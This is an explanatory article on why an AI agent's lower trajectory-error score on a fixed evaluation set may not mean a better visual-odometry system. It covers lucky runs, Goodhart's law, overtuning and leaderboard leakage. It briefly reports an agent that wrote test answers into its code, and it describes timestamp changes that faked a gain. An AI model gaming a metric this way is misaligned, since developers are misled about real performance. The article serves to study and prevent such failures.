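# How an AI agent can lower a trajectory-error score on a fixed evaluation set without improving the system

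## Trajectory error, the evaluation set and the agent's loop

Visual odometry estimates a camera's motion from the video it records. Robots, drones and headsets rely on it indoors, underground and in other places satellite positioning does not reach. Some systems also build a map as they go and correct their estimates when they return to a place they have already visited, which is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). Engineers compare versions of this software by trajectory error, roughly the distance between the estimated path and the device's actual path. They have long lowered this error by repeatedly adjusting settings and testing them on recorded data. AI coding agents can now do this unattended.

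A lower error score from such an agent can mean that the system improved. It can also mean that the agent kept a lucky run, that the settings happen to suit the recordings in the evaluation set, that a change in the program affected how the error is calculated, or that the program contains the answers.

Suppose a developer gives an agent the visual-odometry software of a small indoor robot and six recordings to test it on. The example and its numbers are invented. Before the agent changes anything, the trajectory errors on the six recordings are 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 18 cm, with a mean of 10.0 cm. The developer tells the agent to lower the mean.

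A scene here is one recorded sequence in one place, and the sample size is best counted in scenes. A recording may hold thousands of frames, but frames from one corridor share a floor, lamps and a way of carrying the camera, so six scenes are closer to six independent observations than to thousands. The mean also depends heavily on one scene. The 18 cm scene accounts for 30% of the total error, and reducing its error to 12 cm would lower the mean from 10.0 to 9.0 cm with no change in the other five.

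### How the error is computed

The usual measure is the absolute trajectory error (ATE), which some papers and tools call absolute pose error (APE). Later work commonly cites the definition in *A Benchmark for the Evaluation of RGB-D SLAM Systems*, by Sturm, Engelhard and colleagues. They filmed an office and an industrial hall with a depth camera while eight motion-capture cameras tracked the depth camera's movement. The tracked path is the ground truth, the reference for scoring the estimated path. Sturm and colleagues put the absolute error of that reference below 1 cm, so errors of 6 to 18 cm would be well above that.

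The two paths do not start out comparable. The software places the origin of its coordinates wherever the camera was at the start, and the tracking system has an origin of its own. The scorer therefore pairs up positions by timestamp, lays the estimated path over the true one as closely as it can, and measures what distance remains:

$$\mathrm{ATE}=\min_{s,R,t}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert q_i-(sRp_i+t)\right\rVert^2}$$

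Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th estimated position, $q_i$ the true position at the same moment, $R$ a rotation, $t$ a shift and $s$ a scale factor. A small room and a large one can produce the same images in a single camera, so $s$ is free for single-camera systems. For systems that recover real distances, $s$ stays at 1.

The minimum can be computed exactly, and *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?* (Lee and Civera, 2022) gives the steps. The first step subtracts each path's centroid from its positions. The centred estimates and centred true positions then form the columns of two matrices, $E$ and $G$, with the singular value decomposition $EG^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The best rotation is $R=V\,\mathrm{diag}(1,1,\pm 1)\,U^{\top}$, where the sign is chosen to rule out mirror images. The best scale, if scale is free, is $\sum_i G_i^{\top}RE_i \,/\, \sum_i E_i^{\top}E_i$. The best shift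 then moves the estimate's centroid onto the true centroid.

The choice of alignment can change the error even when the estimated trajectory stays the same. Suppose the true positions along a short corridor are 0, 5 and 10 m and the estimates are 0, 5.1 and 10.2 m, so that the software overstates every distance by 2%. The root-mean-square error is 12.9 cm with no alignment and 8.2 cm with a shift. With a shift and a free scale factor it is zero, because shrinking the estimate by about 2% makes the paths coincide.

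Squaring the distances also has a drawback. Lee and Civera complain that once an estimate contains a few gross errors, ATE hardly responds to anything else. If 99 of 100 positions are off by 5 cm after alignment and one is off by a metre, the root-mean-square error is 11.2 cm. Reducing the error of the 99 good positions by a fifth, to 4 cm, lowers the score only to 10.8 cm. An agent that reads this score after each change would see almost no gain from a real improvement like this, but a large gain from anything that reduced the error of the single bad position.

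Relative pose error compares the motion the software estimated with the actual motion over a fixed interval, such as one second, and averages the difference along the recording. It measures drift, the gradual accumulation of small errors, whereas ATE compares positions to measure whether the path as a whole has the right shape. Sturm and colleagues found that the two were strongly correlated in their experiments and often ranked systems in the same order.

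Engineers now mostly leave the arithmetic to standard tools. In *Evaluating ORB-SLAM 3 Performance Using a Photogrammetry-Based Reference Trajectory*, for instance, Galvão, Regner and colleagues used the open-source package evo to align the paths and compute both errors. They obtained their ground truth in a less standard way, reconstructing it offline from full-resolution copies of the same images the SLAM system processed, after checking the method against a laser interferometer on a 3 m guide rail. This method is cheap and needs no tracking cameras, but a fault in the shared images could affect both paths alike and so not show up in the comparison.

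### What the agent can change

A typical visual-odometry program picks distinctive points in each image, finds the same points in the next image, discards matches that do not fit a single camera motion, and computes the motion from the rest. Every stage has settings. In *Online Adaptation of Visual Odometry Frontends with Image-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nascivera, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to adjust three of them while the camera runs: a threshold for how sharply a corner must stand out (210 values), the width of the image patch that the tracker follows (3 to 41 pixels, 20 values), and the distance by which a match may miss before the program rejects it as an outlier (0 to 3 pixels, 100 values). Those three settings alone allow 420,000 combinations, and the developer has six scenes for choosing among them.

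The number of features per image is another common setting. *VSLAM-LAB* (Fontan, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a framework for running SLAM experiments in bulk, gives a sample file for a parameter sweep in which two rows specify 500 features and differ only in the lower of two corner thresholds, 7 against 10. Systems that close loops also have thresholds for how closely the present view must match an old one before the software treats them as the same place. A threshold that is too strict leaves drift uncorrected, while one that is too loose makes the software merge two similar-looking corridors and bend the whole path to fit.

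Some settings affect performance much more than others. *Parameter Sensitivity Analysis for Aerial LiDAR-Inertial Odometries in low-altitude flights* (2026) uses 140,000 performance records from systems that combine a laser scanner with motion sensors to identify the influential parameters, so that engineers can search a smaller space. An agent with access to the source code has a larger space to search than the settings alone, because it can also rewrite the matching, the filter, or the way the program writes out its trajectory.

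### The search loop

The agent works in a search loop in which it proposes a change, runs it, reads the score, and keeps or discards the change. In 2026 a minimal version of this loop became popular as autoresearch, named after a repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In the original, an agent edits a script of about 630 lines that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, and checks the result, repeating this for hundreds of experiments. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reduces the pattern to a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one editable file.

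Their own task was far from odometry (matching speech transcripts to verses of the Quran), but they wrote their protocol down in enough detail to carry over. With the six scenes put in, one round goes like this:

1. The agent reads its instructions and the log of earlier attempts and settles on one idea, such as raising the number of features per image from 500 to 800.
2. It edits the one file it may touch and commits the change to version control before testing it, so that every attempt leaves a trace.
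3. It runs the scorer, which it may not edit. The scorer runs the odometry software on all six recordings, aligns each estimated path with the ground truth, and returns six errors and their mean.
4. It adds a row to the log with the time, the version, the errors and the verdict.
5. If the mean fell, the change stays. If not, the agent resets the file to the previous version.
6. It begins again, until the budget runs out or about fifteen experiments have passed without improvement.

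Askarbekuly and colleagues allowed 30 experiments or one hour, whichever came first, and told the agents to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026) the agent likewise edits a single file. It keeps its memory in a table of names, ideas and scores, and its prompt includes an instruction not to stop and ask a human whether to continue. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) applies a similar loop to scientific software for graphics processors, where the agents try to improve performance and the program must still pass correctness tests. Trajectory error usually lacks that second check because it is itself the measure of correctness, so when the error falls without a real improvement, there may be nothing else in the loop to show it.

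The quality of the proposals also changes as the loop runs. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) examined public logs of agents improving machine-learning code and found that 70% of modifications helped in the first two iterations, against 43% from the sixth iteration on. Nobody has shown that odometry follows the same pattern. If it does, more than half of the later proposals don't help, and step 5 has to reject them based on differences of perhaps a few millimetres. As Fontan and colleagues note, most visual SLAM systems also produce a somewhat different trajectory on each run. A useless change will therefore sometimes pass by chance.

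Freezing the scorer and the data prevents the crudest shortcut, editing the scorer, but other shortcuts remain. The agent controls the code that produces both the estimated path and its timestamps. An agent that can work out the right answers for individual test items can also write them into its program, as one of the two agents did in the first of Askarbekuly and colleagues' studies.

### Visible, held-out and blind scenes

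The six scenes in the example are the visible set, the fixed recordings whose score the agent sees after each change. Held-out scenes are recordings that the developer keeps out of the loop and uses to check the agent's result or to choose among several results. With a blind test set, another party holds the ground truth, which neither the agent nor the developer sees. The developer submits estimated trajectories and receives a score.

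These sets differ in who sees what, and their names can mislead. Karpathy's repository scores its language model on "validation" text, which suggests data kept apart, but the agent reads that score after every run, so the text is a visible set. A developer can make held-out scenes less useful as an independent test in much the same way, by repeatedly checking the held-out score and sending the agent back to work.

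This field has long used blind test sets. Sturm and colleagues split their recordings in two, released the training part in full, and scored the test part only through the benchmark's website to prevent over-fitting. The ETH3D SLAM benchmark, which has 56 training and 35 test datasets by Fontan and colleagues' count, also keeps some of its ground truth private.

The developer's target is low error in places that nobody has recorded yet. The agent optimises a proxy for it, the mean error over the six visible scenes. The generalisation gap is the difference between the score on the visible set and the score on new scenes of the same kind. The scenes must be of the same kind because a system tuned in offices and tested in a forest may do worse for reasons other than the tuning.

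### Goodhart's law

The classic account of how proxies fail when used as targets comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

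In the example, the regularity is that versions with lower error on the six scenes also tend to have lower error on other scenes. Benchmarks would be pointless without some regularity like this. The pressure on it comes from the agent's search loop.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as one instance of the law and models the measure as $M=G+\xi$, the goal plus a discrepancy. If $\xi$ follows a normal distribution, optimising $M$ has only a weak harmful effect. If $\xi$ has a thicker power-law tail than $G$, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ turns negative among the highest values of $M$, and the top scorers are worse than the runners-up. Odometry may be closer to the second case, since a setting can reduce the error by a centimetre on six scenes and lose track of the camera altogether on a seventh.

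Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between proxy and goal:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, as when the agent keeps a setting because one run happened to go well.
- Extremal: at extreme values of the proxy the relationship seen at ordinary values no longer holds, as when an outlier threshold squeezed to suit six sharp, slow recordings leaves hardly any points to track once the video blurs.
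- Causal: an intervention changes the proxy without acting through the goal, as when new timestamps on the output lower the error while every estimated position stays where it was.
- Adversarial: an agent whose goals differ from the developer's brings about the collapse, as when an agent bent on a low score stores the six answers in the program.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the four variants often occur together, and odometry has a case that is hard to classify. Settings that fit the six scenes too closely look regressional if the peculiarities of those scenes count as noise, but Manheim and Garrabrant mention out-of-sample prediction under the extremal heading. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two problems to that between interpolation and extrapolation. This helps somewhat, since a new office much like the old ones would then raise the regressional problem,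 and a dark stairwell would raise the extremal one.

A forum reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, since a lucky run can overstate a real improvement without any regularity collapsing. The adversarial label is also hard to apply to coding agents because it requires a judgement about the agent's goals, whereas anyone can find stored answers in the source code without knowing those goals.

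### Three separate questions

Suppose the agent returns a version with a mean error of 8 cm. The developer still has to ask whether the error is as low on new scenes, whether the score measures accuracy properly, and whether accuracy is what the user needs. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

The score may not hold on other data. Fontan and colleagues stress that visual SLAM performance depends heavily on the scene's texture and depth and on how the camera moves. Engineers ordinarily tune on recorded data and then freeze one configuration, but Nascivera and colleagues point out that the configuration that scores best on a benchmark may not be the best one where the robot is used. Their controller, which chooses its three settings anew from the current image, lowered mean ATE by 3.8% to 8.7% on three real-world benchmarks compared with a fixed configuration.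 The gain is modest, but it suggests that no single configuration was best throughout.

More recordings would not reveal a fault in the measurement itself. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case, in which agents modified a SLAM system that combines laser, camera and motion sensors. Over fourteen drone recordings, the mean error was 9.37 cm for the stock system and 5.01 cm for the agents' version, which had a lower error on thirteen recordings and tied on the other. Li and colleagues do not claim this difference as a gain in accuracy. The agents' version stamped each position with the time of the laser measurement, while the stock version used the time of publication, and the scorer pairs estimated and true positions by those stamps. On the ten recordings where both versions could be paired under one rule, the mean difference shrank to less than a tenth of one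 percent. Held-out scenes would very probably have shown the same false improvement, since it appeared on nearly every recording.

Even a real reduction in error that generalizes may not be what the user needs. Sturm and colleagues warn that a good trajectory does not guarantee a good map, because a small mistake in the map can put an obstacle in a doorway and stop the robot from working there. On a small drone, computing time can matter more than centimetres of error, and the agents of Li and colleagues did reduce it. Their version skips camera updates when the laser data already determine the position, which cut the measured visual processing time by 72.4% on average. The saving was 22.1% by a more conservative count that includes laser processing.

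## Choosing the best of many noisy scores

An agent that keeps the version with the lowest error will usually report an improvement even if none of its changes improves the system. This happens whenever scores vary for reasons unrelated to quality and the agent tries enough versions.

In the six-scene example, a change's true effect is the average difference it makes to the error over all indoor places of the same kind. Suppose the agent tries 200 changes, all with a true effect of zero. Their scores on the six recordings will still differ, and the agent will keep the change with the lowest score.

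### Where the variation comes from

Part of the noise in a score comes from which scenes happen to be in the set. A wider tracking patch might lower the error by 1 cm in plain corridors and raise it by 1 cm in cluttered offices. If corridors and offices are equally common, the wider patch has no effect on average, but a set of four corridors and two offices would show a gain of 0.33 cm. Running the software again would not reveal the mistake, because the same six scenes would give the same gain.

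The software also causes variation between runs. Outlier rejection often relies on random samples of the matches, and in multithreaded programs, small differences in timing can change which frames enter the map. Suppose the error of an unchanged program varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.6 cm on each scene. The six-scene mean then has a standard deviation of 0.24 cm. An agent that ran this program ten times and kept the best run would report a gain of almost 0.4 cm without editing anything.

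Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, can make runs repeatable, but the agent can then tune the seed like any other setting. In the progress chart that Karpathy published with autoresearch, the last improvement the agent kept was changing the seed from 42 to 137. After a later session, Karpathy noted that seed 137 had not helped in that session.

If a system contains a neural network, the seed may also set the network's initial weights. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) trained seven extra copies of a small language model to see whether earlier improvements of at most 2% could be noise. Changing the initial weights affected the results considerably, but randomness in the rest of training had little effect.

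### The expected minimum

Suppose that, with all these sources combined, the difference in error between a useless change and the baseline has a standard deviation of 1.2 cm on each scene. If the scenes vary independently, the mean difference over six scenes has a standard deviation of $1.2/\sqrt{6}=0.49$ cm. A useless change would then appear to lower the error by at least 0.49 cm about one time in six.

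With more candidates, what matters is the average size of the luckiest result. For $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum is

$$\kappa_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative probability. The factor $\Phi(x)^{k-1}$ is the probability that all the other draws fall below $x$, and $k$ counts the ways to choose which draw comes out on top. By symmetry, the lowest draw lies $\kappa_k$ standard deviations below the mean on average. For 200 candidates $\kappa_k$ is 2.75, so the best score falls by $2.75\times0.49=1.35$ cm, from 10.0 to about 8.65 cm.

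| Useless candidates tried | Expected best, in standard deviations | Apparent gain, 6 scenes | Apparent gain, 60 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.75 cm | 0.24 cm |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.00 cm | 0.32 cm |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.35 cm | 0.43 cm |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.59 cm | 0.50 cm |

Testing fewer candidates is a weak protection, because choosing the best of 30, the limit Askarbekuly and colleagues set for their agents, gives three-quarters of the apparent gain from choosing the best of 200. Using ten times as many scenes reduces the apparent gain by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or a little over three, whatever the number of candidates.

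The agent's log would also look like evidence of real progress. If the agent keeps each candidate that beats the best score so far, it will keep about five of the 200 on average, roughly three among the first 20 and two among the other 180. A developer could easily mistake this pattern for a search that found the big improvements early and then ran into diminishing returns.

For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, a simpler upper limit on the expected apparent gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$. To derive it, let $X_i$ be the apparent gain of candidate $i$ and $M$ the largest of the $k$ gains. For any positive $t$, $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]}$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[e^{tM}]$, which is at most $\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}[e^{tX_i}] = k\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[M]\le \ln k/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln k}/\sigma$.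 For 200 candidates, the limit is 1.59 cm and the exact value is 1.35 cm.

The limit also holds for correlated candidates, because the derivation doesn't assume independence. An agent's candidates tend to have correlated errors, since they are mostly edits of one file and are all compared with the same baseline. If the baseline happened to score badly, every candidate looks better by the same amount, which doesn't affect which one wins. When every pair of candidates' errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected gain from selection shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\kappa_k$, or 0.95 cm in the example at $\rho=0.5$. That value is realistic for at least one kind of loop, in which language models rewrite their own instructions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) found that candidates from the same round of such a loop shared roughly 40 to 56% of their noise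 variance.

Experiments on data with nothing to find show the effect directly. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, shuffled the diagnoses in two sets of gene-activity measurements, so that no classifier could do better than chance except by luck. They then tried 124 variants of standard classifiers and kept the lowest error rate. Over repeated shuffles its median was 31% on the colon cancer data and 41% on the prostate cancer data. (Chance isn't always 50%, since a classifier can simply guess the commoner class, so these figures don't measure the bias by themselves.)

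Developers can make a similar check on a real search. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examines a run of GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts. GEPA tested nine candidates on 100 questions, and the score rose by 1.3 points. If none of the nine had been better than the original, the best would typically still have gained 2.6 points by chance, so the observed gain was weak evidence of improvement.

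The count $k$ should include versions that nobody logged, such as a dozen image resolutions that a developer tried before starting the agent. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that people often try several ways of preparing their data without realising that this is tuning too. They simulated such a user on data about the cost of palliative care, trying 16 combinations of preparation steps and scoring each on the data used to fit the model. In the worst case, the reported share of variance explained exceeded the share on new data by a median of 0.25. Most of that gap was ordinary overfitting, since it was already 0.18 without any tuning, but the informal search widened it.

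### When some changes really help

Real searches usually contain some useful changes. Suppose the true reductions in error, $\Delta$, vary between candidates with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.3 cm around zero. The agent sees $m=\Delta+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has the same standard deviation as before, $\sigma=0.49$ cm. If both are normal and independent, the expected true reduction given the measured one is

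$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid m]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta,m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)}\,m=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,m=\frac{0.09}{0.09+0.24}\,m\approx0.27\,m$$

The same factor applies to the winner, because the agent chose it using only the measured reductions. If the candidates are independent, the other candidates' measurements carry no information about the winner's true effect.

The measured reductions have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.09+0.24}=0.57$ cm, so the best of 200 shows a gain of about 1.6 cm, of which about 0.43 cm is real. The agent reports a mean error of 8.4 cm for a system whose error on new scenes is about 9.6 cm. With 60 scenes, the fraction of the gain that is real rises to 0.79. The reported gain drops to 0.93 cm, but the real gain increases to 0.73 cm.

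In decision analysis this is called the optimiser's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even if every option's estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated. With three equally good options and estimates with a standard deviation of 1, the expected overestimate is 0.85. It shrinks as the options grow further apart, but the winner's score can still be too high when the best option is chosen. The 2006 paper understated the remaining overestimate because its simulation contained an error. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, when each option is one standard deviation better than the next, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average, instead of the 0.22 first published.

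The regressional variant of Goodhart's law describes the same loss, and here that loss accounts for 73% of the reported gain. Hu and Tang work out an extreme case in which every proposal is equally harmful and the loop draws fresh test items each round. The loop accepts proposals that look good by luck, so the system gets steadily worse even though every accepted change shows a measured gain. Suppose each change adds 0.1 cm to the true error and the agent tests one change per round on six new scenes. It would accept about 42% of the changes, and after 30 rounds the true error would be almost 1.3 cm higher.

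Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking the estimates before comparing or reporting them, as in the formula above. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply the same idea to online experiments, where companies tend to launch features whose effects were overestimated. The developer doesn't know $\tau$ but can estimate it from the agent's log. If the measured reductions of the 200 candidates have a variance of 0.33 and the scene-by-scene differences imply a noise variance of 0.24, the remaining 0.09 is an estimate of $\tau^2$. Hu and Tang tried a version of this on candidates from loops that had run with 256 test items, using each candidate's results on only 16 of them. With shrinkage, the winners' average advantage over the other candidates in their round was within 0.6 percentage points of its value on held-out items. Without shrinkage,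 it was 5.0 points off. However, the shrinkage factor they estimated from any single run was imprecise.

Shrinkage still leaves a bias if the estimate of $\tau$ is wrong. If the developer assumes the true effects vary by 0.3 cm when they vary by only 0.1 cm, the shrunken estimate for the best of 200 is 0.37 cm, but the real gain is about 0.05 cm.

Shrinking every estimate by the same factor also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent would pick the same candidate and only the forecast would improve. Shrinkage can affect whether to keep that candidate when most proposals do harm, because estimates should then shrink towards a loss instead of zero. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round were improvements. If the average proposal in the odometry example raised the error by 0.3 cm, the developer should expect a benefit only from a change that showed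 a gain of more than 0.8 cm. Stricter rules of this kind are sensible for a single decision, but over whole runs the ones Hu and Tang tested did no better than keeping every apparent improvement.

Their results support the basic calculation. For changes accepted in the first round, when no earlier selections could affect the result, the measured gain exceeded the held-out gain by an average of 9.1 points with 16 test items, against a predicted 9.0. The excess was 3.2 points with 64 items, against a predicted 3.8, and 0.1 with 256 items, against a predicted 1.3. These averages cover only 72 changes, and the predictions were off by several points in individual settings. By the end of complete runs with 16 items, the score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy, but those runs also reused the same items every round, which is a separate problem.

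### Overtuning

An inflated score is harmless if the chosen version is still the best one available. The best evidence on the separate question of whether the search has made the system worse comes from hyperparameter optimisation, the automatic tuning of machine-learning settings. The comparison with coding agents is fair because both kinds of search keep whatever scores best. Fortune (2026) reported that some critics saw autoresearch as little more than a rediscovery of such methods, while Karpathy replied that some of the older methods were far less powerful.

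Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define overtuning by looking back over the settings that held the lead during a search. Write $\lambda_t^*$ for the setting with the best validation score after $t$ trials, and $\mathrm{test}(\lambda)$ for a setting's true error. Then

$$\text{overtuning}_t=\mathrm{test}(\lambda_t^*)-\min_{t'\le t}\mathrm{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$$

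Suppose four successive leaders in the odometry search have visible errors of 10.0, 9.4, 8.9 and 8.6 cm and true errors of 10.0, 9.6, 9.8 and 10.1 cm. The final generalisation gap is 1.5 cm. Overtuning is 0.5 cm, because the final leader's true error is 10.1 cm and the second leader's was 9.6 cm. If the true errors had been 10.0, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7 cm, the gap would be 1.1 cm but overtuning would be zero.

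Schneider and colleagues also divide overtuning by the largest true improvement any leader achieved. In the first case, this gives $0.5/0.4=1.25$. A ratio above 1 means the search ended with a worse setting than it started with.

A reanalysis of seven public collections of tuning runs covered neural networks, decision-tree methods and other learners on many datasets. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and in 70% the search lost less than a tenth of the achievable improvement. In about 10%, the chosen setting was worse than the default or the first one tried. That 10% figure excludes the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved test performance by more than 0.001. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs showed some and over 15% ended up worse than they began.

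Schneider and colleagues modelled 14,400 runs of 500 random settings each, on ten classification problems, to find what affected overtuning. Longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, though the effect levelled off. The type of learner mattered most. CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, had five times the odds of a simple linear model. Using 5,000 data points instead of 500 cut the odds by 47%. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many splits of the data, cut them by 38% compared with a single split.

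Other remedies had mixed results. Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past scores to choose the next setting, made overtuning slightly more frequent but reduced its size by about a quarter. Stopping early helped only a little, perhaps because it can also end a search before it finds a better setting. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque in which choosing the winner on a separate set of data made matters worse because it left less data for the search. A developer with only six scenes would face the same trade-off.

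None of these runs involved odometry or a coding agent, so the 10% is not a forecast for either. But the smallest datasets in the 14,400 runs had 500 data points, and six scenes are unlikely to be safer. For odometry software with nothing to train, the closest counterpart to repeated cross-validation is to score every candidate on more scenes and average several runs of each. The extra runs help less than the extra scenes. Suppose the standard deviation per scene is 1.2 cm, and run-to-run variation alone would give 0.6 cm. Averaging five runs of every candidate then lowers the apparent gain from the best of 200 useless changes from 1.35 cm to only 1.20 cm, because most of the variation comes from the scenes.

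## How repeated scoring leaks the evaluation set, and how to limit it

The calculation for the luckiest of 200 changes assumed that no change depended on the scores of the others. That assumption fails in a search loop because the agent reads its log before each proposal. Statisticians call it adaptive data analysis when the results of earlier tests influence which tests come next on the same data. Each score carries a little information about the six scenes, and the agent can combine information from many scores in a later version. The visible error can then fall much further than if the agent only picked one lucky version.

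Suppose an agent tests ten changes that have no true effect, and each one's measured effect comes entirely from the choice of scenes, with the same standard deviation of 0.49 cm on the six-scene mean. If the agent tests them separately and keeps only the best, it will report a gain of about 0.75 cm. But the usual loop keeps every change that lowers the mean and builds the next one on top of it. About five of the ten will appear to help, by 0.39 cm each on average. If their effects add up, the agent will report a gain of almost 2 cm.

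### Combining lucky submissions

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far this can go. They studied machine-learning competitions of the kind run by the company Kaggle, in which participants predict labels that the organiser keeps secret and a public leaderboard shows how many they got right. Their attack earns a good score without any attempt to solve the problem:

1. Generate $k$ random lists of zeros and ones, each with a guess for all $n$ labels.
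2. Submit every list and note its error.
3. Throw away the lists that got more than half of the labels wrong.
4. For each label, take the majority vote of the remaining lists, and submit the result.

A random list gets half of the labels right on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The lists that survive step 3 are the luckier half, and they are right on about $1/2+0.4/\sqrt n$ of the labels. With 4,000 labels that is only 50.6%. The vote magnifies this small advantage, because the expected lead of right votes over wrong ones grows in proportion to $k$, while the random fluctuation in the vote grows only with $\sqrt k$. As long as $k$ is well below $n$, the combined list is right on roughly

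$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac kn}$$

of the labels. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels this comes to about 61%. The best single list out of 1,000 would reach only 52.6%, since the advantage from picking one winner grows with $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. Blum and Hardt prove that the bias from their attack is at least of order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

They also ran it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The combined list's error was well below one half on the leaderboard but stayed near one half on the other 8,000 labels. Rounding the scores would have to be very coarse to help. The proof covers any rounding finer than about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 1.6 percentage points for the 4,000 leaderboard labels, and Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places was much finer than that.

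Although a coding agent is unlikely to submit random trajectories, one that tests many small edits and merges all those that seemed to help is following the same procedure, with edits in place of lists. This requires neither an intent to deceive nor a long chain of dependent steps, since only the last submission in the attack depends on earlier scores.

### Fixed and adaptive questions

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) studies how many population averages can be estimated accurately from the same $n$ examples. Each score is one such estimate, for example of one version's average error over all indoor places.

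An evaluation set can accurately answer a very large number of questions if the developer writes them all down in advance. Suppose each answer is an average over $n$ independent examples, with values between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one answer is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $m$ questions, the probability that any answer is off by that much is at most $m$ times this bound, so the number of examples needed grows only with $\ln m$. With 5,000 examples and 200 fixed questions, all the answers are within 3.0 percentage points of the truth with at least 95% probability. Doubling the number of questions increases this margin to only 3.1 points.

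Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to a question that someone chose after looking at the answers. Dwork and colleagues give a small example with $d$ measurements on each of $n$ items, all of them pure noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An analyst first asks whether each measurement is positive or negative on average, and then adds up the measurements with matching signs, scaled so that the sum also has a standard deviation of 1. Its true mean is zero, but on the same items it averages

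$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi n}}$$

With 500 measurements and 5,000 items, the spurious effect is 0.25 standard deviations. Keeping it at a fixed size requires the number of items $n$ to grow in proportion to the number of measurements $d$, so the data needed for adaptive questions can grow linearly with the number of questions.

Collecting fresh data for every question would avoid the problem, but 200 rounds with six new scenes each would take 1,200 scenes. Dwork and colleagues found that adding noise to each answer makes the data needed for $m$ questions grow roughly with $\sqrt m$ instead of $m$. Slower methods need even less data, but their running time can be exponential in the number of attributes. The noise makes each answer less precise, but it keeps later answers accurate by hiding the peculiarities of individual examples, which an agent could otherwise exploit in later questions.

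### How much a few answers can reveal

The developer can limit how much the agent learns instead of adding noise. Suppose the developer tells the agent only whether each version beat the previous best, yes or no. Fifty answers can form $2^{50}$ different sequences. With the agent's random choices held fixed, each sequence leads to exactly one final version, so the developer could in principle list all those versions before recording any scenes. The calculation for fixed questions then applies to the whole list.

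Write $|\mathcal M|$ for the number of possible descriptions, here the sequences of answers. Hoeffding's inequality gives a failure probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ for each version on the list. Multiplying by $|\mathcal M|$, setting the product equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every version's measured score is within

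$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score. The underlying argument comes from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state it in this form and apply it to AI agents that do machine-learning research. It holds under four conditions:

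- The developer fixes the set of possible descriptions, and the rule that turns a description into a version, before seeing the evaluation data.
- The agent learns about the evaluation data only through the description.
- Every example's score lies between 0 and 1.
- The examples are independent draws from the population the developer cares about.

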